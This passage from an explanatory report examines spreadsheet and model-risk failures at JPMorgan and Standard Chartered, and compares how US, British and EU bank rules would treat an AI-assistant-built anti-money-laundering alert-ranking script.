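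A mistake like this is hard to see in the results. A daily move of 4.8% looks as plausible as one of 9.5%, and because the error shrinks every move by the same proportion, a volatile rate still looks more volatile than a calm one. Anyone who checked the spreadsheet against a single example worked by hand would have found the error.

VaR fell by half at the end of January, but the formula error may not explain the whole fall. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR, but could not determine how much it had lowered VaR. The error may not have affected every instrument in the portfolio, and the way different rates moved together would have offset part of its effect. The task force also could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet. In addition, the new model used a different method, which the investment office had expected to produce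 a lower figure even if every formula was right.

In May 2012, JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the investment office's average value at risk (VaR) for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The difference reflects both the change of method and all the new model's errors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any single error.

### How much of the loss the spreadsheets explain

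The $6 billion loss came from the trades, and the wrong formula was part of a tool for measuring risk. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the bank put only part of the blame on the spreadsheet error. *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a news report that the campaign group Better Markets reposted, went further, describing the loss as "fueled by the adoption of a formula that understated risks".

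The task force mainly blamed a poorly conceived trading strategy, the traders' failure to understand and report its dangers, and weak supervision as the portfolio grew. It also counted the approval and operation of the VaR model as a failure of risk control. The Senate subcommittee agreed that the model had helped hide the risk. It further found that traders had overstated the value of their positions to conceal losses, and that the bank had misinformed investors and regulators.

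The spreadsheets probably made it easier to run up the loss, but neither inquiry established how much smaller the loss would have been without them. A correct VaR figure might have kept the investment office above its limit and forced it to stop buying. Most of the portfolio's growth came while the reported figure was too low, which supports this view. However, the subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers often responded by raising the limit or criticising the measure. They could have responded to an accurate VaR the same way, since they had already raised the VaR limit in January.

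### Who answered for the model

The modeller could explain how the model was supposed to work. But for months nobody at the bank noticed that the formula did something else, even though the modeller and the reviewers all had the expertise to read it. In early May, after losses exceeded the model's predictions, the bank asked a member of the Model Review Group to re-examine the model. The bank found the faulty division only after it had decided to drop the model. Even a task force with full access to the bank's records could not date the error, because a spreadsheet that staff fill in by hand doesn't normally record who changed a cell or when.

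The Model Review Group approved the model on the condition that the investment office automate the calculation. It is harder to say who was responsible for that condition. Neither the office's own risk managers nor the reviewers followed up. The bank had a written objection and a plan to address it, but no one was responsible for stopping the model from running when the plan lapsed.

No one had a strong reason to repair the model while it was producing convenient figures. The modeller reported to a trader whose desk gained room to trade when VaR fell. Duties were formally segregated, because a separate group approved the model, but the desk whose risk it measured controlled it from day to day. The bank eventually replaced the model instead of repairing it. By April 2013 it was using at least its fourth VaR formula for these positions since January 2012, according to the report that Better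 Markets reposted.

The bank paid most of the penalties. In January 2013 it agreed to consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main supervisor of national banks. JPMorgan Chase noted in a filing that many of the remedies the orders required matched its own task force's recommendations. Those two regulators and three others fined the bank later that year. In its settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the bank admitted some of the regulator's findings and neither admitted nor denied the rest.

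| Regulator | Fine in 2013 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | $300 million | Poor risk management and oversight of the trading |
| Federal Reserve | $200 million | Poor oversight by the parent company |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | $200 million | Misstated results and weak internal controls |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | £137.6 million (about $220 million) | Weak controls and a failure to be open with the regulator |
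| CFTC | $100 million | Manipulative trading in credit derivatives |

The total was a little over $1 billion, or about a sixth of the trading loss. Shareholders bore both.

Several people lost jobs or pay. Ina Drew, the head of the investment office and a 30-year veteran of the bank, left within days of the first announcement of losses, as *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* reported. The investment office's finance chief resigned. The bank's chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, stepped down but stayed on as a vice chairman. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012. The task force had concluded that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told".

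The authorities pursued individuals over concealment, not over the spreadsheets. US prosecutors charged two London employees in 2013 with hiding losses, but dropped the charges in 2017. In 2016, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Achilles Macris, who had run the investment office's international business from London, £792,900 for failing to tell it about the portfolio's difficulties. No regulator fined the modeller or the reviewers. That seems fair to the modeller, who had asked for help, but it means that nobody outside the bank held any individual responsible for the formula or for approving a process the reviewers knew was error-prone.

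### Why the model guidance did not prevent it

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk management in April 2011, nine months before the bank approved the new model. The guidance called for independent checks on models before and during use. JPMorgan had a group for this purpose, which identified the copying and pasting as a weakness.

Part of the problem was that the group concentrated on the model's method and on test results that the investment office supplied. A reviewer who finds a method sound can still miss a wrong formula in the spreadsheet that carries it out, unless they read the formula or recalculate its results independently. The group also required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with the losses that followed.

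Even a perfect review in January might have missed the error, which may have entered the spreadsheet later. Staff kept working in the files by hand every day, so approval of one version offered little assurance about the next. For a tool as easy to change as the alert-ranking script, a bank would need to record each change and repeat the relevant tests.

The OCC, the bank's supervisor, did not make up for these weaknesses. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank had told the OCC that it had breached its VaR limit and that a new model would sharply reduce the VaR figure. OCC staff did not question the change at the time. The guidance gave them grounds to question it, but they would have had to notice that the bank was getting back under its limit by changing the measure while its positions grew.

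### Standard Chartered and the cell that revealed an error

In December 2021, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in the UK, fined Standard Chartered £46.55 million for misreporting its access to US dollars. American Banker's *StanChart hit with $61 million fine after spreadsheet error* attributed the most serious misstatement to a mistake in a single spreadsheet cell, but the PRA's *Final Notice* (2021) gives a different account of the cause.

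The PRA had asked the bank to report daily how long it could keep meeting its dollar payments if it lost access to currency markets and almost all wholesale funding. The PRA expected at least 91 days. The bank found five errors in these reports between March 2018 and May 2019, four of which made its position look stronger than it was.

In November 2018, treasury staff noticed that the reported figure looked too healthy compared with another internal measure. They traced the discrepancy to a spreadsheet cell that showed about $10 billion. The cell related to liabilities, so its value should have been zero or negative. The error came from the reporting system that fed the spreadsheet. The system counted collateral that clients had placed in an account at a clearing house, but not the bank's obligation to return it. This overstated the bank's dollar position by $7.9 billion.

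The spreadsheet therefore helped staff discover the error, but it could have helped them much sooner, because the misstatement had begun in April. Before each submission, a second check compared selected cells in two documents to make sure the figures matched. Such a check catches copying mistakes but misses a wrong number that appears in both documents. A rule that flagged any positive value in that line would have been more useful.

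Once it knew about the error, Standard Chartered could reconstruct far more than JPMorgan had. It recalculated its position for each affected day and, counting a later error as well, found that it had fallen short of the 91-day requirement on about 40 of 413 days. On four occasions, it could have lasted fewer than ten days.

But the bank took four months to tell the PRA. Treasury staff met the regulator every fortnight during that time and typically presented the dollar figures without mentioning that colleagues were investigating them. The PRA accepted that they had not meant to mislead it, but held that the bank should have reported the possible error at once and explained the cause later. A bank that discovers a fault in an AI-built tool could easily make the same mistake, particularly if nobody there can read the code and finding the cause takes weeks.

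In the notice, the PRA penalised only the bank, for its weak controls and for the delay. The reporting team in London had only about six people, lost two of them in mid-2018 and could not find qualified replacements. The PRA acknowledged that hiring was difficult but counted the staff shortage among the bank's failings. It reduced the fine by 5%, partly because the bank had found and corrected all five errors itself, and then by a further 30% because the bank settled early.

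## Bank model risk guidance in the United States and Britain

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced the guidance on model risk management that was in force when JPMorgan approved its faulty spreadsheets. The new guidance is narrower and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, software that follows fixed rules without an underlying theory, generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It therefore doesn't cover many of the tools that employees build with AI assistants. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for banks are broader and explicitly mention end-user computing applications.

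### How banks manage model risk

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the OCC and often called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model results. It set out what a bank should do with a model from first design to retirement. The invented script that ranks money-laundering alerts can illustrate this, assuming for now that it counts as a model.

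The bank first has to know that the model exists, so someone keeps an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry lists the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any limits on its use, the date of its last update, and the names of the people who developed and validated it. A variation that needs its own validation gets its own entry. The copy of the script on the shared drive arguably became such a variation when a colleague asked an AI assistant to move car dealers down the list.

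Documentation should let someone who has never seen the model understand how it works, what it assumes and where it stops being reliable. An AI assistant can draft the documentation in minutes, but the analyst could not check the draft against the code. A complete draft would mention that the script treats a blank country field as no risk, and a reader who knew about money laundering could spot the problem without reading the code.

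Validation tests whether the model works as intended, and validators should generally have no stake in the result. They examine the model's design and the evidence behind it, for instance by asking why a large payment should count as much as a risky country. They also try unusual and extreme inputs, such as an empty field.

Another part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares the model's results with what happened. Alerts near the top of the list should lead to reports to the authorities more often than alerts near the bottom. But the team never reaches the bottom, so it can't make this comparison unless analysts also investigate a random sample of low-ranked alerts. If 2% of a large pool of neglected alerts deserved a report, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^100). The sample could still miss the launderer with the blank country field,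 who might account for only a few alerts, but a single test with an empty field would reveal the fault.

Staff monitor the model for as long as the bank uses it. They check that the incoming data remain accurate and complete, compare the results with those of other methods, and look into cases where users override the model. The 2011 guidance also called for control over the code, so that only approved people could change it and an auditor could later see every change. By contrast, anyone with access to the team's shared drive could change the script.

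The regulators' guiding principle for this work was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They need the right incentives, competence and influence. The analyst's colleagues understand money laundering, but the list saves them time every morning. The regulators warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A programmer in the IT department could read the code but might have no power to stop a compliance team from using it. JPMorgan's reviewers were competent and formally independent, but nobody made the investment office meet the condition the reviewers had set.

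These practices largely establish who can explain a tool, who approved it and who must repair it. Under the 2011 guidance, each model also had an owner with "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". But none of this applies until a bank decides that a tool is a model.

### The definitions of 2011 and 2026

On 17 April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change to national banks, also withdrew a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems, the analyst's field.

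| Part of the definition | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of tool | "a quantitative method, system, or approach" | "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" |
| What the tool applies | "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" | "statistical, economic, or financial theories" |
| What it produces from input data | "quantitative estimates" | "quantitative estimates" |
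| Inputs based on expert judgement | Covered if the output is quantitative | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Excluded by name | Nothing, though more qualitative approaches fall outside the definition | Simple arithmetic, "such as those found within spreadsheets"; deterministic rule-based processes and software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them; generative and agentic AI |
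| Controls for tools outside the definition | "a rigorous control process" for more qualitative approaches | Whatever the bank's own risk management and governance practices indicate |

The word "complex" is new, and the regulators do not say how complex a tool must be. They describe complexity as a matter of degree and say it raises a model's risk, so two banks could reasonably classify the same small tool differently.

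Dropping "mathematical" from the definition matters for tools that use mathematics but no statistics, economics or finance. For example, a program that divides alerts among analysts so that everyone finishes on time may use sophisticated optimisation. There was a fair case for calling it a model in 2011, but the case is weaker now. Dropping "techniques, and assumptions" has a similar effect. The script treats a blank country as harmless, which is an assumption but hardly a theory.

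The exclusion for spreadsheets covers only simple arithmetic. JPMorgan's VaR model ran in Excel but would still count as a model because it used statistical theory to estimate losses. The faulty division inside it was simple arithmetic, so the same mistake could fall outside the guidance if it occurred in a separate spreadsheet that only calculated daily changes in market rates.

The new guidance also drops some warnings and requirements that would have suited tools built by staff. In 2011 the regulators described "user-developed applications, such as spreadsheets or ad hoc database applications" as "particularly prone to model risk". The 2026 guidance omits this warning and the detailed request for control over code changes. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the timing now depends on the model and how often it changes. The regulators said in 2011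 that banks "should" keep a model inventory, and they now describe keeping one as "common industry practice".

Effective challenge remains much the same, calling for people with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But the regulators now add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This gives a small compliance department more freedom to choose a reviewer, but also makes it easier to choose a close colleague of the person who built the software.

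### Three versions of the alert-ranking script

Whether the 2026 guidance covers the alert-ranking script depends on how the script works. The regulators have not ruled on a tool like this and do not discuss software that AI assistants write, so the answers below are an interpretation of the guidance. The bank in the example, with $40 billion in assets, is large enough to be among those the regulators mainly had in mind.

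Suppose the script follows fixed rules. It gives an alert 3 points for a high-risk country, 2 points for a payment above $50,000 and 1 point for each earlier alert about the same customer. An $80,000 payment from a high-risk country by a customer with one earlier alert scores 6. If the country field is blank, the alert scores only 3 and drops down the list. The guidance excludes this version as deterministic rule-based software because the same input always produces the same score and no statistical, economic or financial theory determines the points. The exclusion would be less clear if someone had set the points by analysing which past alerts led to reports, because the design would then use statistical theory.

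Alternatively, the script could fit a statistical model to the bank's records. It would examine thousands of past alerts and find the weights that best separate the ones the bank reported from the ones it closed. A common method, logistic regression, adds up the weighted factors to get a score s and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

With s = 1, the estimated chance that an alert deserves a report is 73%. If a high-risk country adds 2 to the score and the country field is blank, s falls to −1 and the estimate to 27%. This version uses statistical theory to turn data into a quantitative estimate, so it is a model if the bank considers it complex enough. It would also get relatively strict treatment, because Federal Reserve guidance generally considers models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements riskier than others.

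The script could also send the details of each alert to a language model every time it runs and request a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The guidance excludes this version because the language model is generative AI, even though the script does the same job and returns a number. A capable language model might give an alert a higher score because of the blank field, which the other two versions would not do unless someone had set them up to. But it may score the same alert differently on another day or after its supplier updates it, and nobody can find the reason for a score by reading the script.

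An AI assistant could have written any of these versions. The assistant is generative AI, but a script that adds up points or runs a logistic regression contains no generative AI. The regulators exclude generative and agentic AI models but confirm that their principles apply to traditional statistical models, with no exception for models that AI wrote. On this reading, whether the guidance applies depends on what the tool is, regardless of who or what wrote it. A bank's credit model is still covered if an assistant wrote it, and a simple script that sorts a list does not become a model because an assistant wrote it.

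This rule is sensible for engineers, who know what they have built, but it is harder to apply to vibe coding, because the analyst asked only for a ranking and left the method to the assistant. An assistant might answer the same request with fixed points or with a regression, and an analyst who can't read the code may not know which. A colleague who later asks the assistant to "learn from last month's decisions" could turn an excluded tool into a model in five minutes without realising it.

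The same fault can therefore have the same consequences in a tool that the guidance covers and in one that it excludes. A blank field pushes a money launderer down the list whether the script uses fixed points or the regression, but the guidance calls for an independent check only if the script contains a statistical model.

### What a US bank must still do

The guidance is not binding, even for tools that count as models, and the regulators state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although smaller banks may also need it if they rely heavily on complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking.

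Two footnotes limit this freedom. In footnote 1, the regulators keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. The bank in the invented case has a legal duty to report suspicious activity whether or not the script was a model. Under footnote 3, which excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, a bank's own risk management and governance practices guide the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

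A bank therefore can't use the exclusion to defend a complete lack of controls. But footnote 3 does not specify an inventory, a validator or a test, so an examiner who considers the bank's controls too weak has to argue from general principles of safe banking. The bank can reply that it used its own judgement, as the regulators told it to. The examiner may find this argument easier to win after a failure than before one.

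The regulators announced in April that they would issue a request for information on model risk management "in the near future", with particular attention to banks' use of AI. Regulators use such requests to gather evidence and opinions from banks and the public, which can lead to new guidance. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported in mid-May that the request was still only planned, and by early December there was no public sign that the regulators had issued it.

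Examiners were already asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and many of these banks are too small for the federal guidance to be very relevant. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

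The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners published on 4 November, is the most detailed federal document so far. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic AI, including much of what the April guidance left out. Its sixteen components include a defined purpose for each system, human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and records that an auditor can follow.

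For the version of the script that calls a language model, an examiner could use the framework to ask what it is for, who may run it, which data it can read and who is accountable for it. The examiner could ask the same questions about the AI coding assistant, whichever version of the script it wrote. Vibe coding could therefore come to an examiner's attention even if the tools it produces are too simple to count as models.

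The OCC also suggests sorting tools by the consequences of failure, their power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This approach fits the alert-ranking script much better than the April definition does, because the harm came from how the bank used the list and not from any complexity in the code.

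Still, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. It lists many steps that a bank "may" take, such as recording a system's purpose and permitted data before deployment and again after a material change. The fixed-points script probably falls outside both the April guidance and the framework. It is not a model under the guidance, and because it only sorts a list, it is neither generative nor agentic. General duties of sound management still apply to it, but neither document gives an examiner a specific question to ask about it.

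### The broader British approach

Britain's equivalent is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also called SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The PRA also expects a named senior manager to be accountable for the bank's whole model risk management framework.

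The PRA groups "end-user computing (EUCs) applications", calculators and other calculation methods as "quantitative methods". Where these support business decisions, good practice includes testing them "for correct implementation and use". Models are a subset of these methods whose results are uncertain estimates or predictions, so a bank should also check that a model's assumptions are valid and that the model suits the decision it supports.

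A British bank within the scope of SS1/23 would therefore have a reason to test the fixed-points script without first deciding whether it is a model, because the script is an end-user computing (EUC) application and affects which alerts staff investigate. A test for correct implementation would check whether the script scores alerts as the team intended, including alerts with missing data.

The British definition of a model is also broader than either American one. It keeps the "mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" of the 2011 US text but allows the output to be qualitative. A statistical script that labels alerts "high", "medium" or "low" is therefore more clearly a model in Britain than in the United States, where the definition requires a quantitative estimate. Banks noticed the difference when the PRA consulted them, and the PRA explained in its policy statement that it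 wanted to include AI systems with qualitative output, such as those that recommend products to customers. The principles apply to any technology and don't exclude generative AI, so the version of the script that calls a language model would probably be a model too.

SS1/23 also extends in part to some tools that are not models. According to the passage quoted in *Model risk management*, a guide from the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars, a bank should consider applying parts of its model framework to "deterministic quantitative methods such as decision-based rules or algorithms" if they "have a material bearing on business decisions and are complex in nature". Several banks objected during the consultation that a broad reading could include tools that nobody normally treats as models. The PRA kept the passage and gave examples of highly complex systems that might qualify, including electronic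 trading and anti-money-laundering systems.

This passage may not cover the fixed-points script. The script has a material effect, because it determines which alerts the team never sees, but it only adds up three numbers, which is not complex. A supervisor could argue that the script is now part of the bank's anti-money-laundering system, which is complex as a whole. Even if the passage doesn't cover the script, the bank would still have reason to test that it is implemented correctly.

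The British approach also has a large gap, because SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have the PRA's permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The PRA first proposed principles for all the firms it regulates, then narrowed the scope because it had not yet settled its definition of smaller, simpler firms. Other firms must still manage the risks of their models, but the detailed expectations of SS1/23 do not apply to them. A mid-sized British bank that calculates its required capital with the regulator's standard formulas could therefore be outside SS1/23, while an American bank of the same size is within the main audience for SR 26-2.

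In April 2026, six days after the US regulators published their new guidance, the PRA made minor amendments to SS1/23. According to the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), firms do not have to meet the expectations in SS1/23 to get permission to use internal models, and a firm that receives this permission for the first time has 12 months to comply. The PRA also told firms with internal models to assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23 instead of an older statement. The amendments did not change how SS1/23 treats EUC applications or deterministic methods.

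### Arguments for and against the narrower scope

The case for the American approach is mostly about cost. Validators are expensive specialists, and AI assistants let staff build tools much faster than anyone can review them. If an independent review took two working days, a bank with 500 small tools would need 1,000 days to review each one once, more than four years of one person's time. Many of the tools would have changed before the reviewer reached them. That time might be better used to review a credit model that affects billions of dollars in loans.

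The OCC had already told community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year, and that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it did so, provided the approach suited its risks. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the regulator described this as the first step in a review of its model guidance for banks of all sizes. The OCC (2026) added in a May news release that most community banks are well managed and engage in low-risk activities.

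There is also a technical argument for leaving generative AI out. The regulators call it novel and rapidly evolving, and guidance written for credit-scoring models may not suit it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is otherwise critical, but agrees that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful use of them. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation.

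The article argues that the regulators removed an ill-fitting framework without replacing it. Its main concern is AI agents that pass work to one another, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. It also challenges banks to show that they have inventoried every AI tool in use, including those on personal accounts, and to name the person accountable for each agent in a critical process. It argues that policies and approved-tool lists are not enough without evidence that employees follow them. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) likewise argues that banks must confront the risks of generative and agentic AI, even though the technology's rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical.

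Some politicians want stronger supervision. State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal regulators who left agentic AI out of their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

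The OCC's November framework partly addresses the complaint that nothing replaced the old guidance for generative AI, at least for the banks it supervises. Critics have focused less on the exclusion of rule-based software, which may matter more for tools that office staff build. A program that sorts alerts, matches ledger entries or counts days to a deadline usually runs without statistics or a language model once it is finished, so it falls outside the definition of a model even if a bank depends heavily on it.

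Cost is a good reason to give most of these tools little attention, but a weaker reason to exclude them altogether. The 2026 guidance already allows a bank to only identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. Treating rule-based tools the same way would cost far less than full validation, and it would give the bank a record of the alert-ranking script and a reason to review it again once the whole team depended on it. Britain's principles come closer to this approach, because they call for basic testing of EUC applications that support business decisions and reserve more demanding checks for models and for complex tools with material effects.

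But a wider definition alone would not have prevented the failure. The 2011 guidance relied on model owners to tell the bank promptly about new and changed models. The analyst did not think of the script as a model and told no one outside the team about it, so it would have been missing from the inventory under the old guidance too. To find such scripts, a bank has to look for software rather than models. European Union law also treats systems that staff build outside the IT function as software.

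## The European rule for systems built outside the IT function

The European Union's rules on how financial firms develop software also apply to tools that staff build outside the IT department. They are part of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which the EU adopted to help financial firms withstand cyberattacks and failures of their information and communication technology (ICT). DORA covers how firms manage ICT risk, report major incidents, test their systems and control their dependence on technology suppliers. It has applied directly since 17 January 2025, as the Bundesbank notes in *BAIT / DORA Supervisory requirements for IT and digital operational resilience*.

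The detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). Article 16 covers acquiring, developing and maintaining ICT systems, and its ninth paragraph extends the other eight to systems "developed or managed by users outside the ICT function". Firms should take a risk-based approach to these systems, with more checking where a failure would do more harm.

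This extension depends on who builds or runs a tool, not on whether the tool is a model. If the analyst with the alert-ranking script worked at an EU bank, Article 16 would cover the script whether it added up fixed points, fitted a statistical model or called a language model. The US guidance covers at most the statistical version and is not binding, whereas the European regulation is law. The regulation sets no minimum size for an ICT system, and a bank would find it hard to argue that a few lines of code are too small to count when they read the live alert database every morning and set the order of a team's work.

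### What Article 16 means for the analyst

The duties fall on the bank, which must write a policy and a procedure for its staff to follow. The table shows what each paragraph requires and whose help the analyst would need.

| Paragraph of Article 16 | What the bank must provide for | Who could do it for the script |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secure development practices, requirements that the business side and the tool's owner approve, and protection against accidental or deliberate alteration | The analyst can write down what the script should do; IT would have to help with security |
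| 2 | Testing and approval before first use and after maintenance | The analyst can run tests; someone has to approve the script |
| 3 | Source code review, and a plan to fix the problems it finds | Someone who can read code |
| 4 | Security tests of software packages before or during integration | A security specialist or an automated scanner |
| 5 | Only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised data outside the live environment | The analyst, with a safe copy of the data from IT |
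| 6 | Brief, approved exceptions for tests that need real data | An approver, who also informs the ICT risk function |
| 7 | Controls that protect the source code | IT, which can provide a protected place to store it |
| 8 | Analysis and testing of proprietary software and, where feasible, of suppliers' and open-source code before live use | A security specialist or an automated scanner |

The analyst is the right person to write the requirements, and writing them might have prevented the fault. If the analyst had written that missing information must never move an alert down the list, both the assistant and any later tester would have had a rule for handling a blank country field.

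Testing must show that a system works as intended. Without reading any code, the analyst can run the script on an alert that lists no country. But Article 16 does not specify who chooses the test cases, so a bank could accept the analyst's own check that the top of the list looked right. Having someone else choose some of the cases would be safer, since builders tend to overlook the same possibilities when testing a tool as they did when making it.

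The analyst's first trial would have been a problem because it used last month's alerts, which contain real customer data. Banks must keep their live systems separate from development and testing. They may use real data in a test only for a specific occasion and a limited time, with approval. The analyst could ask the assistant for a program that replaces customers' names with codes, but that program would need to read the real names first. It makes more sense for IT to supply a copy of the alerts with the names already replaced.

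The choice of test data also affects which faults a test can find. A copy of real alerts with the names disguised still has blank country fields. Randomly generated alerts would protect customers' privacy, but they may have every field filled in, which would hide the fault.

The analyst most clearly needs an engineer for code review. The regulation calls for static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which observes the code as it runs. The analyst could run an automated scanner to do some of this work. It might find a password in the script or a package with a known security flaw, including one that the assistant installed without the analyst noticing. It would probably not flag an instruction that gives a blank country zero points, because that is valid code. A person who compared the instruction with the written requirements could see that they conflict.

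### When one person requests, makes and approves a change

Article 17(1)(b) requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. When one of the analyst's colleagues had an AI assistant move car dealers down the list, nobody else approved the change. Under the rule, the colleague could still request the change and make it with the assistant, but someone else would have to approve it.

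The regulation refers to independent functions, so another analyst who uses the same list every morning would probably not qualify. An AI assistant that reviews the change would probably not qualify either, if the colleague decides whether to accept its answer. A financial crime specialist from another department could ask whether car dealers were less suspicious or only more numerous. An engineer might then need to confirm that the new code moved car dealers and nothing else.

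Banks have less obvious room to relax Article 17's requirement for independent approval than to relax the requirements in Article 16. The risk-based approach in Article 16(9) refers only to that article's own paragraphs. Article 17 applies to "all changes to software", and the regulation's preamble states that changes carry risks "regardless of their scale". Still, Article 1 requires firms to take their size, risk profile and complexity into account throughout, so a bank could reasonably use a shorter approval process for a small change, but it would be harder to justify having no independent approval.

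Even short approvals add up across many tools. If a bank had 300 staff-built tools, each changed twice a month, and every approval took 20 minutes, approvals would take 200 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. Each change would also be delayed until it was approved, so staff who built a tool because the IT department was slow might make changes without telling anyone.

Some smaller firms follow simplified rules that require them to test and approve systems before first use and to control later changes. These rules have no equivalent of Article 16(9) and do not explicitly require an independent approver for each change, but their general wording may still cover tools that staff build.

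### Whose login the script uses

Article 21(c) requires banks to limit shared accounts and make sure they can always identify who did what in their systems. The script reads the alert database under the analyst's login, which seems to meet this requirement while the analyst runs it by hand. Once the script runs automatically, the database log shows the analyst opening alerts even when the analyst is on holiday. If a colleague changes a copy of the script that still contains the analyst's password, the log records that copy's activity under the analyst's name.

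The regulation also provides for systems to have their own identities. Following the rule that access should be no wider than necessary, IT could give the script a separate account that can read alerts but not change them. The analyst cannot create such an account alone. With a separate account, the log would distinguish the script's activity from the analyst's, but the bank would still need a record of code changes to know who had moved the car dealers.

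Article 21 also covers combinations of access rights that let someone get around a control. An analyst who investigates alerts and can also edit the ranking has such a combination. A corrupt analyst could push one customer's alerts to the bottom of the list without closing them or leaving a suspicious decision on file. Checking the code once before the script goes into use would not prevent this. The bank would have to stop people who work through the list from changing the live script on their own.

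### The limits of a risk-based approach

The amount of testing must match how critical a system is, which the bank assesses itself. Assessors could disagree about the script. It is more convincing to call it high-risk because it determines which alerts nobody reads, but the analyst would probably write "low-risk" on a form because it only sorts alerts and doesn't close any. A bank could get more reliable answers by asking whether a tool reads live customer data and whether anyone would notice if its results were wrong.

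None of this happens if the bank doesn't know the script exists. Article 4 requires records of every ICT asset, including its owner, its location, the business function it supports and its links to other assets. Article 11 calls for measures to ensure that staff install only authorised software. A bank therefore can't excuse an unregistered tool by saying nobody reported it, but it may still fail to find the tool. A script is a small text file that can run inside a program the bank has already authorised, such as Python or Excel.

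Activity logs may be more useful. Banks must log access to their systems, and an analyst's account that sends the same query at seven every morning, including weekends, is probably running a script. But if the analyst exports the alerts to a file and runs the script on the file, the log may show only an ordinary export.

The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, dealt with this problem more directly in its 2019 guidelines, which asked firms to keep a register of staff-built applications that supported critical functions. It has since repealed most of those guidelines because DORA now covers the subject, according to its *Final report on amending Guidelines on ICT risk and security management* (2025). The asset records required under Article 4 are legally binding and broader than the old register, but the article does not mention staff-built applications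 by name. A bank that asks only its IT department for a list of assets could easily miss the script.

### What the German supervisor has added

In December 2025, BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, issued guidance on the ICT risks of using AI in financial firms (*Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*). BaFin observes that AI assistants can enable business departments to build even complex applications themselves. It explains that the same rules apply whether a person or a machine writes the code.

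BaFin also wants these departments to have suitable knowledge and skills, including for testing. It cites Article 16(9), although that paragraph does not mention skills. A strict reading would rule out an analyst who builds a script alone and cannot read any of it. But BaFin adds that the knowledge people need depends on their task and is more specific for more technical tasks. That would allow the analyst to define and test the ranking rules while an engineer takes responsibility for the code.

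The guidance warns that an assistant may write code that calls an AI service without the user's knowledge, so software that nobody planned as an AI system becomes one. The analyst might believe the script adds up points when it sends each alert to a language model. BaFin suggests static code analysis as one way to find such calls.

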